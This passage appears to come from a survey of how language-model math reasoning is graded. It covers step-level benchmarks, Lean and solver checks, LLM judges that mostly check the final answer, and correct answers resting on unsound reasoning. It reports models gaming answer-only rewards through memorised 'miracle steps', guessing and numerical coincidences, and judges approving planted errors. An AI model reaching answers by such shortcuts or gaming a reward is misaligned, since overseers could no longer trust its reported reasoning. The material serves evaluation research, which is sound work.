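ProcessBench does not record the type of mistake in a solution. *PRMBench* has 6,216 items in nine classes, and it scores graders on every step, not just the first bad one. The table below illustrates the classes with examples of reducing a fraction, mostly 36/84.

| Group | What the grader must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Notice a redundant step | Remarks that 36 and 84 are both even, after dividing them by 12 |
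| Simplicity | Notice circular reasoning | Assumes that 36/84 = 3/7 in order to show it |
| Soundness | Notice a false statement | "84 divided by 12 is 8." |
| Soundness | Notice a conflict between steps | Finds the divisor 12, then calls it 6 |
| Soundness | Notice a rule borrowed from elsewhere | Cancels a shared digit as if it were a shared factor |
| Soundness | Notice a false statement made with great confidence | "Obviously, 84 divided by 12 is 8." |
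| Sensitivity | Notice a missing condition | Calls 9/21 fully reduced without looking for other divisors |
| Sensitivity | Notice a subtly altered truth | "Subtracting the same number from top and bottom keeps the value." |
| Sensitivity | Accept a second correct method | Cancels the prime factors that 36 and 84 share |

GPT-4o injected the errors by rewriting correct solutions from PRM800K to include a given kind of mistake. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable, so a few percent of the items may have bad labels.

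The overall score combines accuracy on good and bad steps, and random guessing gets 50. People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and an early Gemini reasoning model, scored 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only 394 sampled items. A process reward model trained by the Math-Shepherd method scored 47.0, worse than guessing. Redundancy and circular reasoning were especially hard to detect. The openly available process reward models averaged 51.7 on these two classes, which is not so surprising, since a redundant step can be valid.

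Many graders were too lenient. The smaller version of ReasonEval correctly judged 95.5% of the good steps but only 21.2% of the bad ones. Lenient graders look better than they are on the class that tests whether they accept a second method, because its items contain no errors and a grader can get full marks by approving everything. One process reward model scored 99.8 on that class but recognized only 13% of bad steps overall.

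PRMBench also supports the suspicion that a model's best-of-8 score is a poor guide to how well it locates errors. Across seven process reward models, the rank correlation (Somers' D) between best-of-8 and PRMBench scores was −0.05. The Math-Shepherd model, which scored 47.0 on PRMBench, picked right answers slightly more often than a model that scored 65.5.

### Letting a program decide

All of these graders rely on judgment, and even experts disagree about some of the answer keys. If a step is written in a formal language, a program can instead check it by fixed rules. Lean is a formal language widely used for mathematics. A person or a model writes a claim and its proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every inference is valid.

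Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *ProofGap*, used Lean to test models on single steps. They took textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis and turned them into 26,116 small proof tasks, or gaps. Each has the form

Γ ⊢ g

where Γ is the list of facts available at that point in the solution, g is the claim that the step makes, and the symbol ⊢ means that g can be derived from Γ. In one example, the available facts are that f is differentiable and that f(x) = f(−x) for every x, and the claim is that f′(x) = −f′(−x). The textbook gets there by differentiating both sides. The model sees the facts and the claim and has to write a proof that Lean accepts.

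Three models specialized in formal proof closed 32% to 35% of the gaps within eight attempts, but proved only 3% to 4% of the complete exercises. On a balanced sample of 280 gaps, all five general models closed far more than the specialized ones, but two of the five proved fewer of the source exercises than the best specialized model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each closed 87.86% of the gaps within eight attempts, but proved 21.43% and 13.93% of the exercises, respectively. Models that are equally good at single steps can therefore differ a lot in completing whole proofs.

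Much of the drop from gaps to exercises could come from the accumulated chance of failing at least one gap. On a single attempt, GPT-5.6-sol closed 79% of the gaps and proved 13% of the exercises. An average exercise in the full set has 8.66 gaps, and 0.79 raised to that power is also 13%. The comparison is rough because success on one gap is not independent of success on the next. A complete exercise is also harder because the model has to find the intermediate steps itself and fit the entire proof into the same 8,192-token limit.

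ProofGap is thus mainly a test of whether a model can prove parts of an exercise when it fails to prove the whole. Among the exercises that the specialized models failed to prove, 72% to 78% had at least one gap that the model could close, and in about a fifth the model could close at least half of the gaps. ProofGap doesn't test whether a model can spot an invalid step, because all the steps come from textbook solutions and can be proved if the textbook and the translation are right.

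Using Lean to check a model's own steps would create a new form of the inherited-error problem. If a false step is added to the list of facts and contradicts the others, every later claim follows from them, because a contradiction implies anything. The program would have to stop at the first step that fails, much as ProcessBench does.

Lean is also a difficult language, and a model may fail because it doesn't know Lean's large library. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) adds that a Lean proof is typically a record of commands for breaking a goal into smaller ones, which looks rather different from an argument written for a reader. The paper's benchmark, ProofGrid, mostly uses a proof language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. Its problems contain only symbols, with no subject matter, so a model can't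 solve them by recalling facts.

ProofGrid's 15 tasks include writing a proof from given premises, checking someone else's proof, and filling in missing parts. For example, a model might have to prove "not p" from "p implies q" and "not q". In propositional logic like this, a program can determine whether a step follows by trying every combination of true and false. It can therefore show that a step is invalid, whereas a failed search for a Lean proof doesn't establish whether the step is valid. ProofGrid's checker ignores small notation errors and reports the first substantive error, which helps separate bad reasoning from bad formatting.

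On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On MATH-500, which was marked on final answers, the same models scored 87.6%, 91.5% and 91%. Models with similar final-answer scores can therefore differ greatly in their ability to write a proof. The tests differ in subject as well as in marking, so the results do not show that the weaker models reasoned badly on MATH-500. A harder task drops named rules of inference and accepts any step that follows logically, which makes it close to a pure test of validity. On that task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often include an inference in a proof but reject it when it is presented on its own, so the models could recognize some of their bad steps.

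### From prose to formulas

Most reasoning traces are in ordinary prose, which must be translated before a program can check it. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each step as a logical formula, and a program called Prover9 to check whether the step follows from the premises it cites. Prover9 also checks whether the conclusion follows from the original premises that the solution used. The method doesn't need a reference solution, so it doesn't penalize an unusual but valid proof.

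This matters for their benchmark, which asks for as many different proofs of a conclusion as possible. For example, Emma may be able to enter a vault because she has a PIN, because her fingerprint matches, or because she has an escort. Each of the 900 problems has between 2 and 19 valid proofs. Gemini 3 Pro found at least one in 96.11% of the problems, but only 59.60% of all valid proofs. Since the problem states the conclusion, every model is given the last line of its proof, and grading that line would be pointless. When models failed, they often invented an intermediate claim that would lead to the conclusion.

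Wu and colleagues' checker agreed with human experts on 98.80% of steps and 95.22% of whole proofs. The best judge without a solver agreed on 87.19% of steps, even though it had reference proofs to compare with. However, Wu and colleagues made their problems by translating formulas into English, so the text is much tidier than ordinary mathematical writing. They also gave the translating model examples that pair such formulas with their English versions.

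The construction of ProofGap shows some of the ambiguities a translator has to resolve. The notation |x| may mean the absolute value of a number or the size of a set, and f⁻¹ may be an inverse function or a power. A statement about x may apply to every real number or to one x chosen earlier. Writers in analysis also tend to leave out conditions, such as that a denominator is not zero. Xie and colleagues screened their translations for missing assumptions and steps, and had people rule on every Lean version that an automatic reviewer flagged, but they don't claim that these checks guarantee the same meaning. A wrong choice can make a correct step unprovable or an incorrect one provable. So when a translated step fails, the cause may be the reasoning, the translation, or a prover that couldn't find an existing proof.

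Translation can also lose the reason for a step. ProofGap keeps a note of the textbook's method, such as "differentiate both sides", but the note doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. This is harmless for textbook solutions, but it would hide the error of the model that crosses out the sixes. The natural translation of that model's step is 16/64 = 1/4, which is true, so Lean would accept a proof of it. To catch the error, the translator would have to state the crossing-out rule as a general claim, which 13/34 refutes, but a model that writes only "cancel the sixes" has not stated a general claim.

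## Whether automatic judges check the reasoning or the answer

Formal checkers can't process most traces, so testers usually use an automatic judge to find large numbers of false positives. But the judge is given the final answer along with the reasoning, and it may be able to solve the problem itself. If it approves solutions mainly because their answers are right, its score measures little more than final-answer accuracy.

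### CoT-Pass@k

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, built a benchmark score around such a judge. Their CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer is correct and the judge approves the reasoning. It uses the formula for pass@k, but replaces c, the number of correct answers among n samples, with d, the number that are both correct and approved:

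CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

In the earlier example of 10 samples with 2 correct, pass@5 was 78%. If the judge approves only one of the two, CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards a model for each correct final answer. This training raises success on a single attempt, but the base model, without this training, often catches up when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues had inferred that the training adds no new reasoning and only makes the model choose its existing good paths more often. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were false positives.

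Wen and colleagues compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained by this method, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, the base model caught up with the trained model on pass@k but stayed behind on CoT-Pass@k at every k. They concluded that the training does improve reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and disappeared on a set with many physics questions.

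They also give a mathematical argument that rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose a share p of a model's traces is sound, a sound trace leads to the right answer with probability α, and an unsound one does so with probability β. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. The training method reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average for that problem, so what matters is

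- sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) above average
- unsound traces: p(α − β) below average

If p is 0.3, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the average reward is 0.38. Sound traces earn 0.42 more than that on average, and unsound ones earn 0.18 less. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common whenever α is greater than β. This holds only on average, because an unsound trace with a right answer earns the same reward as a sound one. If the training problems were 16/64 and the three other fractions for which crossing out works, crossing out would have a β of 1 and the training would not discourage it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. Late in their training run, their judge still marked the reasoning as flawed for a substantial share of the right answers to easy questions.

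### An audit with planted errors

The whole case depends on the judge noticing bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge systematically through error injection, which means planting known errors in correct solutions. They used 720 solutions with correct answers from two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The problems came from the 2026 AIME (in English, Turkish and Portuguese), a Turkish olympiad, and Portuguese school exams. A program made four altered copies of each solution, for a total of 3,600 versions including the originals.

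Three judges each read every version three times. V4-Flash is a large model from DeepSeek, Qwen3.6 is a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and R1-distill is the small judge that Wen and colleagues used. The prompt, also from Wen and colleagues, tells the judge to go through the solution step by step and to emphasize the reasoning over the answer. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each judge approved in a majority of its readings.

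| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed mid-solution, answer still right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer still right | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| The answer changed everywhere it appears | 25 | 54 | 62 |

The new numbers were near misses, for example off by one or with two digits swapped. Changing a number mid-solution had no measurable effect on any judge. Changing only the final answer lowered the approval rate by 75 points with V4-Flash, 64 with Qwen3.6 and 20 with R1-distill, which still approved most of the wrong answers. The solutions in the last row contain more errors than those in the row above, so a judge that checked the mathematics would approve fewer of them, but V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 approved more.

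Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges' verdicts depend mostly on whether the reasoning and the answer agree. The table suggests that it matters more whether the answer is right. The reasoning agrees with the answer in both the first and last rows, but V4-Flash's approval is 68 points lower in the last, where the answer is wrong. Making a wrong answer agree with the reasoning raises approval by only 7 points. For Qwen3.6, the figures are 44 and 20 points. The judges may have solved the problems themselves or noticed that the last calculation no longer worked. They also caught wrong answers more often when they were far off. When the wrong answer ran through the whole solution, Qwen3.6 approved 71% of answers within 1% of the right value but only 26% of those more than double it.

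Stricter voting didn't help. When all three readings had to approve a solution, Qwen3.6 rejected 19% of the unaltered solutions and 19% of those with a number changed in the middle.

### What the judge adds to pass@k

With 64 samples and k = 64, the gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k is the share of problems with a correct solution but none that the judge approved. Taşaltı and colleagues measured it on the competition problems, using Qwen3.6 as the judge. The gap averaged 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models, the family Wen and colleagues tested, and 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. For one of the newer models, it was zero on all four sets of problems.

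One reason is that the judge approved 94.8% of the newer models' correctly answered solutions, compared with 61.6% for the older ones. CoT-Pass@k is also easy to pass at large k, because a problem counts as solved if the judge approves a single correct solution. If a judge approved each correct solution independently with 60% probability, it would reject all five out of five only 1% of the time, and the newer models often produce dozens. The number of correct solutions can't be the full explanation, though, since the two generations still differed when Taşaltı and colleagues compared problems with equal numbers of them.

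The 61.6% is hard to reconcile with a judge that ignores reasoning. Qwen3.6 rejected more than a third of the older models' correctly answered solutions, though nobody checked at scale whether those rejections were justified. A judge that misses one changed number might still detect a guessed answer or a solution that skips most of the argument, and newer models may produce fewer of these. Wen and colleagues' conclusion could be right for the models they tested, but the evidence for it consists of rejections by a judge that approved 71% of plainly wrong answers in the audit.

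Token limits can also create a gap. A judge that runs out of tokens gives no verdict, so it can't approve the solution. When the judge Gemma4 read solutions that Qwen3.5 models wrote in long-reasoning mode, it hit its limit in 33% to 54% of readings, depending on the problem set. Its average gap was 5.7 points, compared with 1.4 for Qwen3.6 on the same solutions. Counting Gemma4's unfinished readings as approvals removes 92.7% of its gap. This is an upper bound on the limit's effect, because some of those readings would have ended in rejection.

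The solver's token limit affects the scores even more. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, turning on long reasoning lowered pass@64 on the English AIME from 91.7% to 40.0%, because most attempts stopped before reaching an answer. On the Turkish translation of the same problems, it fell only from 88.3% to 85.0%, so the models went from scoring slightly higher in English to scoring far lower. Raising the English limit to about 65,000 tokens brought pass@64 up to 96.7%. Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 were identical in every setting, so judging the reasoning did not change the scores.

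The planted errors are artificial, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the changed number. Solutions to the competition problems typically ran to 12,000 tokens or more, and a reader might reasonably dismiss one odd number in a solution that long as a slip. The newer solvers had at most 9 billion parameters, and no judge was a leading lab's best model, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

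### When judges do find the error

Judges look much better in *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026). The authors took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people had marked every step as good, and had a language model rewrite one step near the middle of each so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. This tests validity, though they call it faithfulness. In one experiment, the three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, saw each solution only up to the rewritten step and had to decide whether that step followed. All three caught 79.8% of the errors.

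A judge that reports an error in every solution would also have a high detection rate, so Mittal and Arike ran the judges on the original solutions too. The next table shows their results alongside the audit's for a number changed mid-solution. "Flagged" means the judge reported an error or, in the audit, did not approve the solution.

| Test and judge | Faulty flagged (%) | Sound flagged (%) | Difference |
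|---|---|---|---|
| One step: GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 71.3 |
| One step: DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 65.1 |
| One step: o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 81.6 |
| Whole solution: GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 54.9 | 34.4 |
| Whole solution: DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4 | 49.3 | 39.1 |
| Whole solution: o4-mini | 94.2 | 40.4 | 53.8 |
| Audit: V4-Flash | 6.9 | 7.1 | −0.2 |
| Audit: Qwen3.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Audit: R1-distill | 8.1 | 9.9 | −1.8 |

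The same judges did worse on the same errors when given a whole solution instead of one step to judge. They raised many more false alarms and identified the right step in only 56% to 68% of the faulty solutions. A judge that sees only the steps so far can't be influenced by the final answer and doesn't have to search for the error.

Even so, a difference of 34 to 54 points is far from zero, so something else must differ between the two studies. Solution length is a likely candidate, since the median solution in C²-Faith has 13 steps. Mittal and Arike's model also wrote each error to break the logic, while the audit's program picked a number at random. A changed number isn't in itself hard to see, since o4-mini caught 93% of the rewritten steps in which only numbers differed. The studies also used different models as judges, and neither varied these factors one at a time.

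The wording of the prompt can have a large effect, but it probably matters less here. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted errors in the records of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. One 14-billion-parameter model was given every step of these records. For errors that left the agent's reply unchanged, it flagged faulty records more often than clean ones by 69 percentage points when the prompt asked only about the reply, and by 100 points when the prompt told it to check each step. But the audit's judges already had instructions to check each step, and they still missed the changed numbers.

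*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* offers more direct evidence that a right answer can mislead a judge. In one experiment, models judged flawed reasoning that came with a right answer. When researchers replaced a model's internal activity at the answer with activity recorded from a wrong answer, the model became more likely to reject the reasoning. The effect of a right answer also depended on the flaw, and models were especially prone to overlook reasoning that was missing or out of order.

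Mittal and Arike found a similar tolerance for missing steps. They deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and asked judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. At the highest rate of deletion, the judges' average ratings were still 2.9 to 3.3, compared with 2.2 from GPT-4.1 when it could see what was missing. The size of the gap is uncertain because the reference rating came from a language model. The result is consistent with the audit, where deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 8 points.

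### Judges against human graders

Planted errors have a known position but may not resemble real ones. Studies that compare judges with human graders avoid this limitation. Many use proofs, which a judge can't grade by their last line because the problem statement already gives it.

For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. All seven automatic judges were more lenient overall. Of the proofs that the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge on this measure, passed 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

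DeepSeek-V3 had the overall pass rate closest to the experts', at 72.2%, but only because its mistakes partly canceled out. It passed 39.6% of the bad proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones. Stricter grading instructions barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts, which went from 0.69 to 0.67. Two of the more lenient judges tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

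Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, report better results on olympiad problems. They measure *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good proofs accepted and the share of bad proofs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The six models they tested scored from 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) to 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The published rates for GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBENCH work out to a balanced accuracy of about 77%. The gap may be due as much to differences between the problems as to differences between the judges.

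Naik and colleagues also found that judges accepted bad proofs in two ways. Sometimes a judge repeated the flawed argument and declared it valid. Other times it invented the missing justification and credited the proof with it, much as judges filled in missing premises on LogicGraph. One of their prompts uses this tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was not trivial.

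A strict step-by-step prompt let almost no errors through, but it also made GPT-5.2 reject so many good proofs that its balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B, a mid-sized open model, found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of 12 prompts, but in only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. This suggests that the model had the mathematical ability to find most of the errors but did not use it reliably. However, another language model had labeled the errors, and people checked only 15 of its labels. Combining the verdicts from a revised set of prompts improved the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1 points.

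Partial credit is harder for judges. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They introduced errors that should cost a certain number of the 7 points, which gave them 48 solutions. They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

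κ = 1 − Σ w(i, j) O(i, j) / Σ w(i, j) E(i, j)

O(i, j) is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and E(i, j) is how often this would happen by chance. The weight w(i, j) is proportional to (i − j)², so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. No model tested with ordinary prompts reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without these was 0.53. Most of the judges that Ospanov and colleagues examined in detail gave too many points. Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 too many on average, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts helped only slightly, as we would expect if a judge keeps making the same mistake.

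A different procedure helped more, raising Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. The model argued for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rated how fair each argument was, making more attempts at the most promising grades. However, the procedure needs a reference solution, and the test used 48 solutions to six problems, a small sample for ranking methods.

Most of these proofs came from models or from edited reference solutions. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, along with 224 answers to the same 14 problems from models told to write like students. Four automatic judges graded both sets using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The best judge matched the experts' mark exactly on 37.9% of the student answers. When a second person regraded 50 of them, the two human marks matched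 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. The automatic judges were off by at least two points on 26% to 49% of the answers.

Every judge did better on the model-written answers than on the students' answers. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, matched the experts on 67.6% of the model-written answers and 37.7% of the students'. A judge that does well on model output may therefore mark students' homework poorly.

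Some disagreements were over how heavily to penalize a mistake rather than whether the judge had detected it. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more. The size of the penalty was the main issue in 26 of them, and the judge often gave credit for later steps that built on a wrong calculation. Many teachers do the same, but this marking scheme didn't allow it. In another 20 cases, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

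### Right for the right reasons

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, which is the judge's own version of a false positive. *Rationale Consistency*, a measure introduced by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tests for this. The data consist of pairs of responses, with the one that human experts preferred and their reasons. A language model splits each explanation into separate points, and Wang and colleagues keep the cases with three to seven. The judge under test then chooses a response and lists its five main reasons. Another model scores how well each of the judge's reasons matches each human point, from 0 to 1, and finds the best one-to-one pairing. The score for n cases is

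RC = (1/n) Σ (total score of the best pairing / number of human points)

One-to-one pairing prevents a judge from earning credit for several points with one vague reason.

In one example, a user asks for short ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly choose the second response. o3 identifies that the first response exceeds the limit and never names the product, and its reasons match three of the four human points. o3-mini credits the second response for its emoji and for a heading that describes the ads as under 100 characters, without checking whether they are, and its reasons match none of the human points. Across the whole test, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4.

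That score is less bad than it sounds, because a judge limited to five reasons can get at most 5/7 on a case with seven human points, and it gets no credit for a good reason that the experts didn't mention. The measure also relies on stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdict. Wang and colleagues call right choices with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that hides its aims, which their results don't show.

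A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. This may be why *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models often picked the preferred response while giving a flawed critique, a mismatch that was rare in its mathematics test. Training can make the problem worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for choosing the right response, its Rationale Consistency fell to 25%, compared with a final score of 37% when they multiplied that reward by a score for the judge's reasons.

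### Checks before using a judge

A judge's scores should change when the reasoning changes and stay the same when it doesn't. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, treat this as a matter of *construct validity*, a term from psychology for whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. They define two quantities:

S = probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it

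R = probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should affect it

A judge that approves everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1, so a tester needs both numbers. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They made some edits that preserved a claim's meaning and others that strengthened it, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319. Most earlier work on judges had measured only stability, and these judges would have scored well on that measure.

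For testing a judge of reasoning, the most important edit adds an error to a solution but leaves the final answer correct. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge publish how it responds to such errors, which takes only a few hundred solutions. The tester should also run the judge on the unaltered solutions and subtract its flag rate there from its rate on the altered ones, to correct for false alarms. In Mohammadi's study, for example, a judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged 34% to 76% of the errors in four classes, although none of those errors affected the reply. It flagged the matching clean records just as often, so it had not detected the errors.

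The judge should also have to name the faulty step, since it may otherwise flag a bad solution because of an imagined error. Testing the judge only on planted errors is not enough, because real ones may be harder to spot. RealMath-Eval suggests testing it on human-graded work from the same kind of writer that it will grade, and measuring how often two people agree on that work. Repeating the test with other prompts would show how much the verdicts depend on the prompt's wording.

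Taşaltı and colleagues advise that anyone reporting a score like CoT-Pass@k also report plain pass@k at more than one token limit. Reports should also include the number of unfinished judgments.

None of these studies establishes a general pass mark, because the accuracy a judge needs depends on how common bad reasoning is. Suppose a judge flags 80% of faulty solutions and 10% of sound ones, and 10% of all solutions are faulty. Out of 1,000 solutions, it flags 80 faulty and 90 sound ones, so most of its accusations are wrong. A tester who knows both rates can still estimate the true share of faulty solutions:

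faulty share = (q − c) / (h − c)

Here q is the share of all solutions that the judge flags, h is the share of faulty solutions it flags, and c is the share of sound solutions it flags. In the example, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. The estimate depends on measuring h accurately, and h will be too high if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. If h and c are equal, as they nearly were for the audit's judges when a number changed mid-solution, the denominator is zero and the judge's flags can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

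## How often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning

The *false-positive rate* is the share of a model's correct final answers that rest on faulty reasoning. Because automatic judges miss errors, the best measurements come from people who read the solutions. These range from 3.4% for the best model Uesato and colleagues trained on grade-school problems to 100% for some models on olympiad problems. Much of the variation comes from how hard the problems are and whether graders count a missing step as a fault.

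### Olympiad problems

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions by two openly available reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems that each have a final answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the solutions and had access to the official ones. Different people reviewed each label in three rounds. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, so a logical gap counted as a fault.

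The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but the graders found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those correct answers. The reasoning was sound for 28 of 52 correct answers to problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, 30 of 52 correct answers to olympiad problems from an online forum, and none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. The IMO sample is small, though. Even if 20% of the models' correct answers to such problems rested on sound reasoning, a sample of 13 would include none of those about 5% of the time.

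Guo and colleagues also write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from the forum problems contain flaws. In their table, 57.7% is the share of correct answers with *sound* reasoning, so they seem to have reversed the figure.

Mahdavi and colleagues reported even worse results earlier in 2025, from a manual analysis of 455 problems shortlisted for the IMO. According to Arkoudas and Batzoglou's summary of those results, 14.3% of o3-mini's correct answers came with a fully correct solution, compared with 12.5% for o1 and none for o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0. For comparison, the experts who labeled ProcessBench found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer on its hardest problems.

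### Kinds of fault

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the false positives of a 4-billion-parameter model into six types. They had trained the model with rewards for correct answers, and four annotators reviewed its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. They give the 16/64 trick as an example of one type.

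| Type of fault | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the result for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
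| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are more serious than others, and other graders might not count them all. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used four types of fault: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. Their annotators could disregard minor errors that didn't affect the final answer, so they might not have counted some of the harmless errors in the table.

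Mang and colleagues then tested leading models on 32 questions. Their small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but every one of those correct answers had been a false positive. Among the leading models' correct answers, false positives made up 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because Mang and colleagues chose questions on which bad reasoning was known to reach the right answer, these rates do not estimate how often the models reason badly in general.

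The selection is less of a problem for comparing the four models, since Mang and colleagues based it on a fifth model. The difference between GPT-5 and o4-mini is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be due to chance.

### Hard problems with guessable answers

Wang and colleagues found that the false-positive rate of a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, rose with the difficulty of the problems. We would expect this even if the model were no luckier on hard problems than on easy ones. As before, let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning and β the chance that an unsound one gives the right answer. If sound attempts always give the right answer, then

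false-positive rate = (1 − p)β / (p + (1 − p)β)

Suppose unsound reasoning still reaches the correct answer with probability β = 0.1. If the model reasons soundly on 80% of its attempts, the false-positive rate, meaning the share of correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning, is about 2%. If it reasons soundly on only 10%, the rate is 47%, because many more attempts can reach the correct answer by luck. Making the answer harder to guess lowers the rate. With β at 0.01, the 47% falls to 8%, and proof tasks avoid the problem of guessing because they have no final answer to guess.

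Extra attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. When Wang and colleagues graded AIME solutions by final answer, pass@N was far higher than the accuracy of the single solution that a reward model picked out of N. The difference was much smaller when people graded the reasoning. The general model Llama-3.1-70B also had a higher false-positive rate on the AIME than a mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters, mostly because it skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

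Mang and colleagues asked their small model for only a final answer, with no reasoning, and kept its 64 most probable candidates. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different numbers chosen at random would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time. The model's candidates included the correct answer for 83% of the problems on which it had taken a miracle step, compared with 63% for other false positives. Mang and colleagues think the model memorized many answers during training. That would explain the miracle steps, although some candidates may instead be educated guesses based on the numbers in the problem.

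Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct answers that a model reached by guessing, numerical search or incomplete enumeration when the problem called for a derivation. The rate was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Such shortcuts were especially common on problems with short, easily checked answers. Among the leading models, the share of correct answers that an automatic judge marked as shortcuts ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%.

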